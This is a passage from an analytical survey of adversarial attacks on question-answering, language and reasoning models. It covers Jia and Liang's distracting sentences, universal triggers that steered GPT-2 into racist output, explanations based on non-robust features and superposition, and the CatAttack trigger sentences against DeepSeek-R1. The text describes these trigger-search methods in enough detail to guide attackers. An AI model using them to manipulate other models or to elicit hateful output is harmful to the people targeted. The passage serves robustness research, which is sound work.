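For "who" and "where" questions, which words surround the planted answer matters much more than their order, so the attack does not depend on one exact string. The "why" trigger almost stops working when its words are shuffled, probably because "because" has to come just before the planted answer. Moving the trigger to the end strengthens the attack on "why" questions but removes more than half of its effect on "who" and "when" questions.

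### A rule that is usually right

Most of these results fit a heuristic that *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) had described two years earlier. The heuristic is to pick a phrase of the right type for the question that is close to important words from it. One of the paper's examples asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The paragraph lists several buildings with their dates, and a reader who looks for a date next to "St. Kazimierz Church" will find "1688-1692" without understanding anything else.

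They designed a simple model, FastQA, around this rule. It scored 77.1 F1 on SQuAD's test set, against 77.3 for the more complex BiDAF. (F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one and here runs from 0 to 100.) Much of FastQA's success came from a yes-or-no feature that marks whether each word in the paragraph also occurs in the question. Adding that feature alone to a basic recurrent network raised the network's score on the development set from 58.2 to 71.8.

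Weissenborn and colleagues then read a sample of FastQA's answers. Of 50 correct answers, 44 fit the heuristic, and applying it too simply accounted for 35 of 55 errors. They believed other models of the time had mostly learned the same heuristic.

The rule also explains why planting a bare answer works better for some questions than for others. Dates and names are easy to recognise on their own, but "to kill american people" only looks like a reason when "because" comes before it. The rule does not explain the odder tokens, such as "bani" and "evergreen" in one of the "when" triggers. Neither word appears near the answer to any "when" question in the data.

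### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang had already exploited the same weakness in 2017, with sentences written for individual questions. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
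3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

The attacker adds the sentence to the end of the paragraph. If several versions remain, the attacker uses the one that lowers the model's score the most. Across 16 published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

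In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of the new errors people made. The attacks failed more often when the original paragraph repeated a phrase from the question word for word. Of the questions that one version of BiDAF still answered correctly after the attack, 41.5% shared a four-word phrase with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. This is what one would expect from a model that selects the passage most similar to the question.

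Jia and Liang call the weakness "overstability", meaning that the model is not sensitive enough to a change that matters. For example, it accepts a sentence about NBC as the answer to a question about ABC. An image classifier that changes its label because of invisible noise has the opposite problem, since it is too sensitive to a change that does not matter.

The universal triggers show both problems. The answer changes when it should not, because the model does not detect that the planted text is irrelevant to the question.

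### How much reading SQuAD requires

A model can succeed with such a rule only if the test questions allow it, and several studies suggest that most of SQuAD's questions do. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) examined 50 questions and found that 92% of the answerable ones needed only one sentence of the paragraph. A model that saw only the sentence with the answer scored 85.1, slightly more than the 83.1 it scored with the full paragraph. Choosing that sentence in advance makes the task easier, but the scores also show that the rest of the paragraph contributes little.

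The sentence containing the answer is often easy to find. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, reported that 76.3% of SQuAD's answers are in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. They also gave the BiDAF model only the first two words of each question, and it still got at least half credit on 22.4% of them. Only 15.7% of the questions could not be answered with either shortcut, and on those BiDAF's score fell from 77.2 to 45.2.

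Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words from questions for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This left an average of 2.3 words. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph described both teams' practice sites. The model still answered correctly, with high confidence, when the question was cut to "Where did practice Super?" People's scores fell from 80.6 on the full questions to 31.7 on the shortened ones.

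These studies do not show that a model can do without the question or the paragraph altogether. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained QANet on versions of SQuAD in which either the questions or the paragraphs carried no useful information. It scored 4.0 with only the questions and 14.8 with only the paragraphs, compared with 79.1 with both. They concluded that SQuAD was designed with unusual care. Similarly, Sugawara and colleagues found that BiDAF scored only 14.9 when it saw just the first word of each question.

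SQuAD therefore differs from SNLI, where a model could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. A SQuAD model has to relate the question to the paragraph, but it can usually do so by matching words and answer types.

### What failure on such a task can show

As with NLI, the training data rewarded a shortcut, so a model's failure on a planted answer has at least two possible explanations. The model may be unable to work out that the planted text does not address the question, or its training may never have required it to learn how. Either would produce the same wrong answer, so the attack cannot show which explanation is correct.

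Changing the training data is one way to test whether a model cannot reason or has only learned a shortcut. Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to BiDAF's training data, and its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the sentences at the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. This doesn't prove that the model cannot reason, because a shortcut was enough to do well on the new training data too.

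Feng and colleagues got a clearer effect by changing the training objective. They trained their model to be uncertain about questions with too few words left. Afterwards, the model needed an average of 5.0 words to keep the same answer, up from 2.3, and its accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. The model could evidently make more use of the question than its original training had required.

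*Models in the Loop* reports results for later models that were trained first on large amounts of general text and then on the ordinary SQuAD questions, with no distracting sentences.

ELECTRA-large, the strongest model in *Models in the Loop* (2021), scored 94.4 on ordinary questions and 85.0 on AddSent. Jia and Liang reported 75.5 and 34.3 for BiDAF. The comparison is rough because papers seem to score AddSent differently (Sugawara and colleagues measured 50.4 for BiDAF), but the gap between the two models is too large for scoring differences alone to explain.

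Training on SQuAD therefore does not necessarily make a model fall for these sentences. The older models probably lacked something that models can learn from general text, but it need not have been reasoning. A model could resist many of the attacks just by knowing, for example, that NBC and ABC are different companies and that this rules out a sentence about the wrong one. For the same reason, a high score on AddSent does not prove that a model reasons.

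The results are even weaker evidence about causal competence. The paragraph already states the answer to a "why" question in SQuAD, so the model only has to find it. None of the attacks used interventional or counterfactual questions.

### Newer models

BiDAF and the other models that Wallace and colleagues attacked are obsolete, but smaller models of more recent design still have trouble with distracting sentences. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, found that ELECTRA-base, with 110 million parameters, gave exactly the right answer to 85.5% of ordinary questions but 68.9% of those in AddSent. Larger models do better. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023), DeBERTa-large reached an F1 score of 86.5 on AddSent, compared with 65.7 for the smaller and older BERT-base.

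Researchers have run related tests on large general-purpose models. In *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023) had GPT-4 edit passages to trigger shortcuts in reading-comprehension models. GPT-4's own F1 score fell by 15% on the edited passages.

*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced SQuAD paragraphs with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. On 234 questions selected because the edits had misled older models, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. That selection makes the test harder than one using ordinary edits. Some of the edits may also have made questions unanswerable. In a related sample of 210 cases that had fooled older models, human checkers judged only 86% to be valid.

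GPT-4o is also old by now, and neither study used universal triggers. But *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, still lose accuracy when their input contains distractors.

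## Nonsense triggers and interference between features

The triggers for SNLI and SQuAD contain recognisable clues, such as "nobody" for a contradiction or "because" for a reason. Wallace and colleagues also found a trigger for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that looks mostly like nonsense. Its six tokens print as three garbled words followed by the name of a racial group. When this string is placed before an ordinary sentence, GPT-2 often continues with racist abuse.

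### A target with no correct answer

GPT-2 continues a text by predicting one token after another. A good language model fits its continuation to the user's words, so no trigger can force exactly the same output on every input. Wallace and colleagues aimed for a type of content instead. With $a$ for the trigger and $x$ for the user's text, their search looked for the tokens that make this quantity as small as possible:

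$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\,x}\sum_{i}\log\big(1-p(y_i\mid a,\,x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\big)$$

Here $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of a hateful text, and $p$ is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to each one given everything before it. The logarithm falls as $p$ rises, so the search favours triggers that make hateful texts more probable. The average is over many hateful texts and user inputs, for which the team first used racist and non-racist tweets. They got similar results with thirty racist statements they wrote themselves and no user inputs.

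They then read 100 outputs from the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and judged 98% to be offensive or about race, and 63% to be explicitly racist. When they gave the model only the last word of the trigger, 2% of 100 outputs were explicitly racist, so the effect depended heavily on the garbled words. The same trigger also worked on the 345-million-parameter version, where 58% of the outputs were explicitly racist and the text was more fluent.

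These outputs are harmful, but they provide little evidence about whether GPT-2 can reason. The argument that triggers show a lack of reasoning depends on the trigger being irrelevant to the correct answer, and a request to continue a text has no correct answer. GPT-2 was trained to predict how text from the web continues, so a hateful continuation can be a good prediction after a hateful opening.

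It is fair to expect an assistant that understands the user's sentence to stick to its subject, but GPT-2 had no training in following instructions, and Wallace and colleagues scored its outputs for racism, not relevance. The case is more useful for asking how a string that means almost nothing to people can affect a network so consistently.

### Changing the words of the trigger

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, first altered the GPT-2 trigger by removing its words one at a time from the left. They generated ten sentences after each removal. Racist sentences became rarer each time, and the last word alone produced none.

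Next they tried all 24 orders of the four words. The trigger still produced coherent racist text in five of the six orders that put the name of the group last, but in only one of the other 18. The position of the name seems to matter much more than the order of the garbled words. However, moving the words also changes how the model splits the string into tokens, so the test does not isolate the effect of order.

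When the team replaced the trigger's last word with the name of another racial or religious group, the model produced racist text about that group. Nationalities had a similar effect, although the search had not targeted them. When the team tried 100 random English words in that position, only five led to problematic text.

The string is therefore partly meaningful. The garbled words may push the model towards hostile writing, while the last word names the target. GPT-2 learned from web pages, and a broken, partly capitalised phrase that ends in the name of a group may resemble the start of a hateful post. If so, the trigger relies on an association in the training data, as "nobody" does, though a less obvious one. Neither team checked this against the training text.

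Subhash and colleagues also looked at attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. They expected triggers to attract an unusual share of attention, but found no conclusive evidence of this for a trigger against a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT. When they fed the GPT-2 trigger to OPT-350M, another language model that it affects, the last word attended strongly to itself. That fits the importance of the last word, but it does not explain what the garbled words do.

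### Where the trigger lies in the model's representations

Subhash and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation. A model's representation of a whole text, like that of a single token, can be pictured as a point in space, and texts on similar subjects tend to lie near each other. The search may have found a string whose point lies among those of hateful texts. The model would then respond to the string roughly as it responds to them, even though a person sees only gibberish.

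They tested this on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 in four steps:

1. They collected ten groups of sentences. These included four variants of the trigger, the hateful statements used in the search and other racist sentences. The remaining groups came from ChatGPT and covered subjects such as climate change, along with positive statements about several racial and religious groups.
2. They ran each sentence through GPT-2 and averaged the final layer's representations of its tokens, which gave 768 numbers per sentence.
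3. They compressed these numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together in a space with fewer dimensions.
4. They measured the distances between the groups.

In three dimensions, the triggers clustered tightly with both sets of racist sentences, apart from the other groups. The triggers were still closest to the racist sentences, on average, when the team varied UMAP's settings, used up to 250 dimensions and measured distance in four ways.

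The team repeated the test with one trigger for claims that the Earth is flat and another for opposition to vaccines. Both triggers lay near their target texts, but they also lay near texts that argued the opposite, and the model's outputs sometimes supported vaccination or rejected the flat Earth. This match between location and behaviour supports the geometric account. It is less surprising, though, because the triggers contain ordinary topic words such as "earth" and "vaccinated", and any text with those words might end up in the same area.

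This evidence is weak. The distance tests cover only three subjects, and the tests that changed words used only one trigger. The researchers tried three compression methods and reported the one that gave the most useful picture, and they acknowledge that compression can leave out part of the structure. The comparison texts differ in style as well as subject, since ChatGPT writes more smoothly than people who write hateful posts, so the trigger could be close to rough writing in general.

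The choice of layer raises another problem. GPT-2 predicts the next token from its final layer, so a trigger that makes hateful words likely should have a final-layer representation similar to that of hateful text, whatever the cause. The result may largely restate the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A stronger test would be to change the representation directly and see whether the outputs change.

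### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The geometric account also does not explain why gibberish can reach that part of the space. The best-developed ideas about this come from research on attacks that mislead image classifiers with faint noise.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these attacks often exploit patterns that really do help to classify images. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

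$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose a visible feature, such as the shape of an animal's ears, has an average score of 0.9, and an attacker can lower it by only 0.1. The feature is still useful at 0.8. Now suppose a faint texture has an average score of 0.3, and the attacker can lower it by 0.5. The texture helps on ordinary images, but under attack its score falls to −0.2 and it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two features, so it rewards a classifier for using both.

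To show that such non-robust features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every image seems to have the wrong label. For example, they might alter the pixels of a dog photograph slightly until a trained classifier labelled it "cat". The picture still looked like a dog, but they labelled it "cat" in the new training set. They then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

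In one version, the target labels were random. In the other, every class had a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs became cats, for example. The table gives percentage accuracy on the unaltered test images. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of a larger dataset.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
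| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

A classifier that learned from the visible content of the images in the last row would call every dog a cat and get almost nothing right. The new classifier got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned mostly from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

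This would also explain why attacks transfer between models. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn the same faint patterns, so an attack on those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the ones that learned more from the mislabelled images were also more vulnerable to attacks made for the original classifier.

If this account is right, some adversarial errors occur because classifiers are good at finding evidence, including evidence that people do not use. The classifier is still wrong about the altered dog, but it can make this error and still have learned something real about dogs and cats.

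### The dispute over leaked information

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to this work in August 2019. One was *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* by Eric Wallace (2019), who was also first author on the study of universal triggers. Wallace argued that the wrong labels had leaked information about the trained classifier that produced them, and that a new network could learn from this information. Researchers call this distillation when they do it on purpose, by training one model on another's outputs.

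He showed that such learning does not require altered images. He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier only briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. He then discarded every image it had labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 images, all with wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then used it to label pictures of clothing. It might label a dress an "8", for example. A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels, recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

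Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that their result held across different network designs, so the new network could not simply have copied the old one's internal weights. It must have learned the features that the old network used, and those features must be useful, or the new network would do badly on ordinary images. They gave the example of a half-trained classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A network that learns from this mistake will also associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

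The reply answers much of the objection. Distillation explains how the information reached the new network, but the information still had to be useful. Wallace's experiments still make the original result less remarkable. They show that a network can learn about digits from pictures of clothing, so a network's success after training on altered images is not enough to show that the alterations contain natural features of the target class.

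Two other responses narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. The version with fixed wrong labels avoids this problem because its robust features point to the wrong class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that do not transfer to other models, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such attacks exist and used them against the distillation argument, since the labels in Nakkiran's data agree with a trained classifier but do not teach a new network to behave like it.

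### Processing artefacts

The exchange left two main descriptions of these patterns, as real regularities in the data or as flaws in a particular classifier. Philosophical work on the results has added a third, that some of the patterns are processing artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise when a signal interacts with the system that processes it. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn does not change. A listener unaware of this effect would draw a false conclusion about the horn, but one who understands it can use it to estimate the train's speed.

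An artefact can therefore be both predictive and misleading, as the patterns in the mislabelled images seem to be. Unlike dataset bias, an artefact depends partly on the network or the training method.

One way to tell them apart is to look for the same pattern with several methods. If it appears with only one, it is more likely to be an artefact of that method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, although they did not present it as a test for artefacts. They trained networks in four ways on datasets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. One way was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used images without labels, for example by training the network to fill in hidden parts of a picture. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used what each network had learned, as a share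 of its accuracy when the network had trained on the original images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest share across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the shares were 0.672 and 0.134. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

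Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a method of training. Their results are evidence against the idea that any learner could find these features in the images. But the team extracted the features from networks trained with labels, so some advantage for that kind of training was to be expected. They also did not identify what in the training produces the features.

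### How stored features interfere

A more specific proposal attributes the weakness to the way networks store information. Many researchers think a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs. For example, a language model may represent thousands of place names, but few of them occur in any one sentence.

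The overlap has a cost. Let $\mathbf{v}_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and let $a_i$ be its activation, meaning how strongly it is present. The layer's activity is the sum of all the active features, $\mathbf{h}=\sum_i a_i\mathbf{v}_i$. To read off feature $j$, the network measures how far this activity points in the direction $\mathbf{v}_j$:

$$\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h}=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i)$$

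The first term is the feature's true activation. The sum is interference, which would be zero if all the directions were at right angles.

Suppose that 50 other features each overlap the target feature by 0.1 and that an attacker activates each of them at 0.2. Every one of them adds only 0.02 to the reading, but together they add

$$50\times 0.2\times 0.1=1.0$$

The network's reading of the target feature is now 1.0, even if that feature is absent. On an ordinary input, perhaps three of the 50 features would be active at that level, and they would add 0.06. A network can learn to ignore small readings, for instance by treating those below 0.3 as zero. That protects it from typical interference but not from an attacker who activates all 50 features at once.

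This picture would explain why an adversarial change can look like noise. The attacker would be altering many features whose only connection to the target is that their directions overlap with the target's.

### Experiments that change the amount of overlap

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea with a toy network from Elhage and colleagues (2022). The network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. It uses superposition, storing more features than it has dimensions, when features are rare but not when every feature is present in every input. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks, varying the share of active features from 100% to 10%.

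They attacked each network with small changes to its input, at most a tenth of the average input's size, and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. The one clear exception was that vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

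Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so the data could explain some of the effect. Gorton and Lewis think this change would, if anything, have hidden the relationship, since fewer active features should make a network harder to attack. They also tested the reverse direction by training networks on attacked inputs, which makes them more robust. When features were equally rare, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

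Gorton and Lewis had only indirect measures for ResNet18, a real image classifier. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust classifiers more accurately, as expected if those classifiers had less superposition. In the last part of an ordinary classifier, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. This increase is consistent with an attack that works through many small overlaps, but they could not change the superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its vulnerability changed too.

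They also suggest that superposition could explain the result with mislabelled images, which Ilyas and colleagues attributed to patterns in the data. If an attack works by activating combinations of useful features that overlap with the target, a network trained on attacked images could learn something about those features.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, first released in October 2025) uses an artificial task with a known correct answer. Each input contains several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The researchers can recompute the totals after any attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

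They forced the network to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, so that the classes had to overlap. Their networks still classified more than 95% of ordinary inputs correctly. Let $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $\mathbf{w}_k$ be the directions that the network uses to read off classes $j$ and $k$, and let $\mathbf{W}_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input. The most effective small change for turning an answer of $j$ into $k$ is then

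$$\boldsymbol{\delta}\propto\mathbf{W}_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_k-\mathbf{w}_j)$$

According to the formula, the attacker should change each piece of evidence in proportion to how well its stored direction lines up with the step from $j$ to $k$, including evidence for classes unrelated to either. The attacks that a standard search found closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0).

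Stevinson and colleagues then gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The network stored each class at right angles to the others, and none of the 1,000 attacks tried at each strength succeeded. Every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

This result depends on how simple the task is. Once the network can keep the totals apart, it can follow the correct rule almost exactly, which leaves nothing for an attack to exploit. Another of their tests supports the same explanation. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes stopped changing the evidence for that class.

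The experiments also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs had no correlations, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs had strong correlations, the networks had nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

The effect was weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and checked whether the overlap between classes predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

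The artificial task is the most useful case for the argument about reasoning. The compressed network has learned something close to the correct rule, which is to add up the evidence and choose the largest total. Nothing in its data rewards a shortcut, and it is right on nearly all ordinary inputs. It still fails under attack because it does not have room to store the totals separately. Such failures therefore do not show that a network has learned the wrong rule, since they can result from how it stores features.

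A network that mixes up its totals never had the exact rule, but neither did a person who usually adds correctly but sometimes loses track of a long list.

### From images to text

None of these experiments attacked a language model. Superposition is very likely in language models. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. But this overlap does not show that a particular attack exploits it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly argues about the image experiments that the formula for the best attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the weakness, and that the evidence from deep networks is correlational.

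Text also gives an attacker less freedom than images do. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, and so activate 50 features at 0.2 each, but in text has to choose whole tokens. Each token initially activates a fixed mixture of features, which later layers change according to the context. There may be no token that activates only the features the attacker wants, at the right strength.

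On the other hand, GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10²⁸ six-token strings. Some of them could produce a harmful combination of features by accident, and a gradient search is a good way to find them. Such strings would probably look like gibberish, since the search would choose tokens for their side effects rather than their meaning.

The results from Subhash and colleagues do not settle whether this happened with the GPT-2 trigger. The order of the garbled words made little difference as long as the name of the group came last, which is what one would expect if each garbled word added its own small contribution to the same features. But an ordinary association between broken, angry-looking text and hateful writing would predict that too. To separate the two, researchers would have to identify the features that the trigger activates in GPT-2, check whether they are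 related to hateful text or merely overlap with features that are, and then remove the overlap to see whether the trigger stops working. (Interference between whole learned algorithms, which can compete to produce an answer, is a different problem from overlap between stored features.)

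## Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

The models in the previous cases answered directly. Reasoning models work in steps and can solve mathematics problems that were far beyond GPT-2 or BiDAF. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for universal triggers against such models. Their best-known trigger is an ordinary sentence: "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." They reported that a set of three such sentences, added to mathematics problems one at a time, tripled the error rate of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

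This attack, called CatAttack, is more relevant to the argument about reasoning than the GPT-2 trigger was. Solving a mathematics problem takes several steps, and a fact about cats does not change the correct answer. But the tripling depends heavily on how one counts the errors.

### Irrelevant clauses in school mathematics

Before CatAttack, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to mathematics problems in their 2024 dataset, GSM-NoOp. For example, a problem about picking apples might mention that five of them are small. A model that subtracts five gets the wrong answer.

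*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving* (2026) compared GSM-NoOp clauses with filler that contains the same numbers but does not suggest a calculation. The filler lowered accuracy by about 7 points when models answered directly and by 5 points when they reasoned step by step. The GSM-NoOp clauses lowered it about 1.5 times as much in direct answers and twice as much in step-by-step ones. Filler without digits had no detectable effect.

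Extra text alone therefore does not explain the errors. The models seem to use every number they can, especially when the wording suggests a use for it. This is a good heuristic for school problems, which rarely include unneeded numbers. But solving a word problem includes judging what is relevant, and the models fail to do that here.

### How CatAttack found its sentences

R1 is slow and expensive to run, so Rajeev and colleagues searched for triggers on DeepSeek V3, a weaker model from the same family that does not reason at length. The search did not use gradients. GPT-4o proposed text to add before or after a problem, V3 tried to solve the modified problem, and a third model compared V3's answer with the answer key. If V3 was right, GPT-4o received the failed text and proposed another, up to 20 times.

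V3 could solve 1,618 of the 2,000 original problems. The search found a version that it got wrong for 574 of these (35%). The team then gave the 574 altered problems to R1, which seemed to get 114 of them wrong (20%). When they checked these by hand, only about 60% still had the same meaning as the original problem, and R1's answer was really wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures. From these the team chose three sentences that one can add to any problem:

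- **General advice:** "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- **Trivia:** "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- **A misleading question:** "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

Only the trivia is clearly irrelevant to every problem. One of the paper's examples adds the advice to a problem about a woman who spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers her costs in ten months. She needs a profit of $2,500 a month, so her monthly revenue is $4,000. With the advice added, V3 answered $4,625. She would need that much if she saved 20% of her profit and used only the rest to recover her costs (2,500/0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625). V3 apparently took the advice as a condition of the problem and calculated correctly.

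The misleading question hints at an answer. A student who heard it from a teacher would have some reason to take it seriously, so a model that gives it weight is not necessarily failing to reason.

The paper's example of this third type also contains a mistake. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. According to the paper, adding the question changes the model's answer from 171.43 to 160. But 160 is correct. If Bob weighs 160 pounds, Jim weighs 40, and 160 − 120 is 40, a quarter of 160. Either the answer key is wrong or the two answers are in the wrong order. A few such errors in the answer key could matter, because R1 fails on very few problems.

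### Did the error rate triple?

Rajeev and colleagues tested the three sentences on 225 problems from nine sources, using R1 and a smaller "distilled" model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs. The table gives each model's error rate as a multiple of its baseline, assuming that the paper numbers the sentences in the same order throughout.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled model |
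|---|---|---|
| General advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Trivia about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Misleading question | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

R1's error rate rose from a baseline of 1.5% to 4.5% when a failure with any of the three sentences counted as an error. R1 therefore still solved more than 95% of the problems whichever sentence the team added. The distilled model's error rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. According to the paper's abstract, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of an error, but in these results it had no effect on R1 and a small effect on the distilled model.

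The combined figure is also misleading, because it gives a model three chances to fail on each problem. Suppose that the sentences have no effect and that R1 fails at random 1.5% of the time. The chance of at least one failure in three attempts is then

$$1-(1-0.015)^3\approx 0.044$$

This is 4.4%, almost the same as the reported 4.5%. The same calculation for the distilled model gives 8.2%, slightly more than the reported 8.0%.

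However, the calculation assumes that failures are independent, and a model may fail repeatedly on a difficult problem. The results for single sentences suggest that this happened. R1's error rates were about 2.6%, 1.5% and 3.0%, which would give a combined rate of 6.9% if the failures were independent. The actual combined rate was 4.5%, about a third less. If chance failures overlap to the same degree, the expected rate without any trigger effect is about 3%, not 4.4%. On this rough estimate, the sentences raised R1's error rate by about half.

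Rajeev and colleagues also do not make clear what their baseline measures. They describe it as a "random success rate" over ten runs per problem, which most naturally means the average share of runs that fail, and the calculation above uses that reading. If they instead counted every problem that failed at least once in ten runs, each problem had more chances to fail in the baseline than under attack, and the true effect is larger than they reported. Elsewhere they mention six runs per problem, and they do not explain how they combined those runs for the three sentences.

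The small sample adds further uncertainty. About three of the 225 problems make up the 1.5% rate, and about ten make up the 4.5% rate. If each problem counts as one trial, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.5% to 4.1% and 2.5% to 8.1%. These intervals overlap, but that does not rule out an effect, because both rates come from the same problems. Still, even with the most harmful sentence, R1 failed only three or four more times than at baseline.

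Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* summarizes a later version of the study, which tested more models on a larger sample of 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It reports that some models became up to 700% more likely to answer incorrectly. Several of the researchers work at Collinear AI, whose *CatAttack* code also uses 1,000 GSM8K problems in its example settings, with six runs per sentence. The larger sample makes the results more reliable, but GSM8K is easy for these models, and when the baseline error rate is low, a small change can look dramatic. A rise from 0.5% to 4%, for example, is a 700% increase. No independent group seems to have published a replication.

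The later version also tested defences. Weights & Biases reports that telling the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced but did not eliminate their errors. Such an instruction cannot teach a model mathematics, so at least some of the errors must have come from how the models handled the added sentence. Further training helped some models, but new triggers still caused failures.

### Longer answers

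The sentences also made models write more, even when the final answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of responses that were longer than the response to the original problem by at least the stated factor. It includes two OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini.

| Model | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| o1 | 26.4 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0 | 16.2 | 4.8 |
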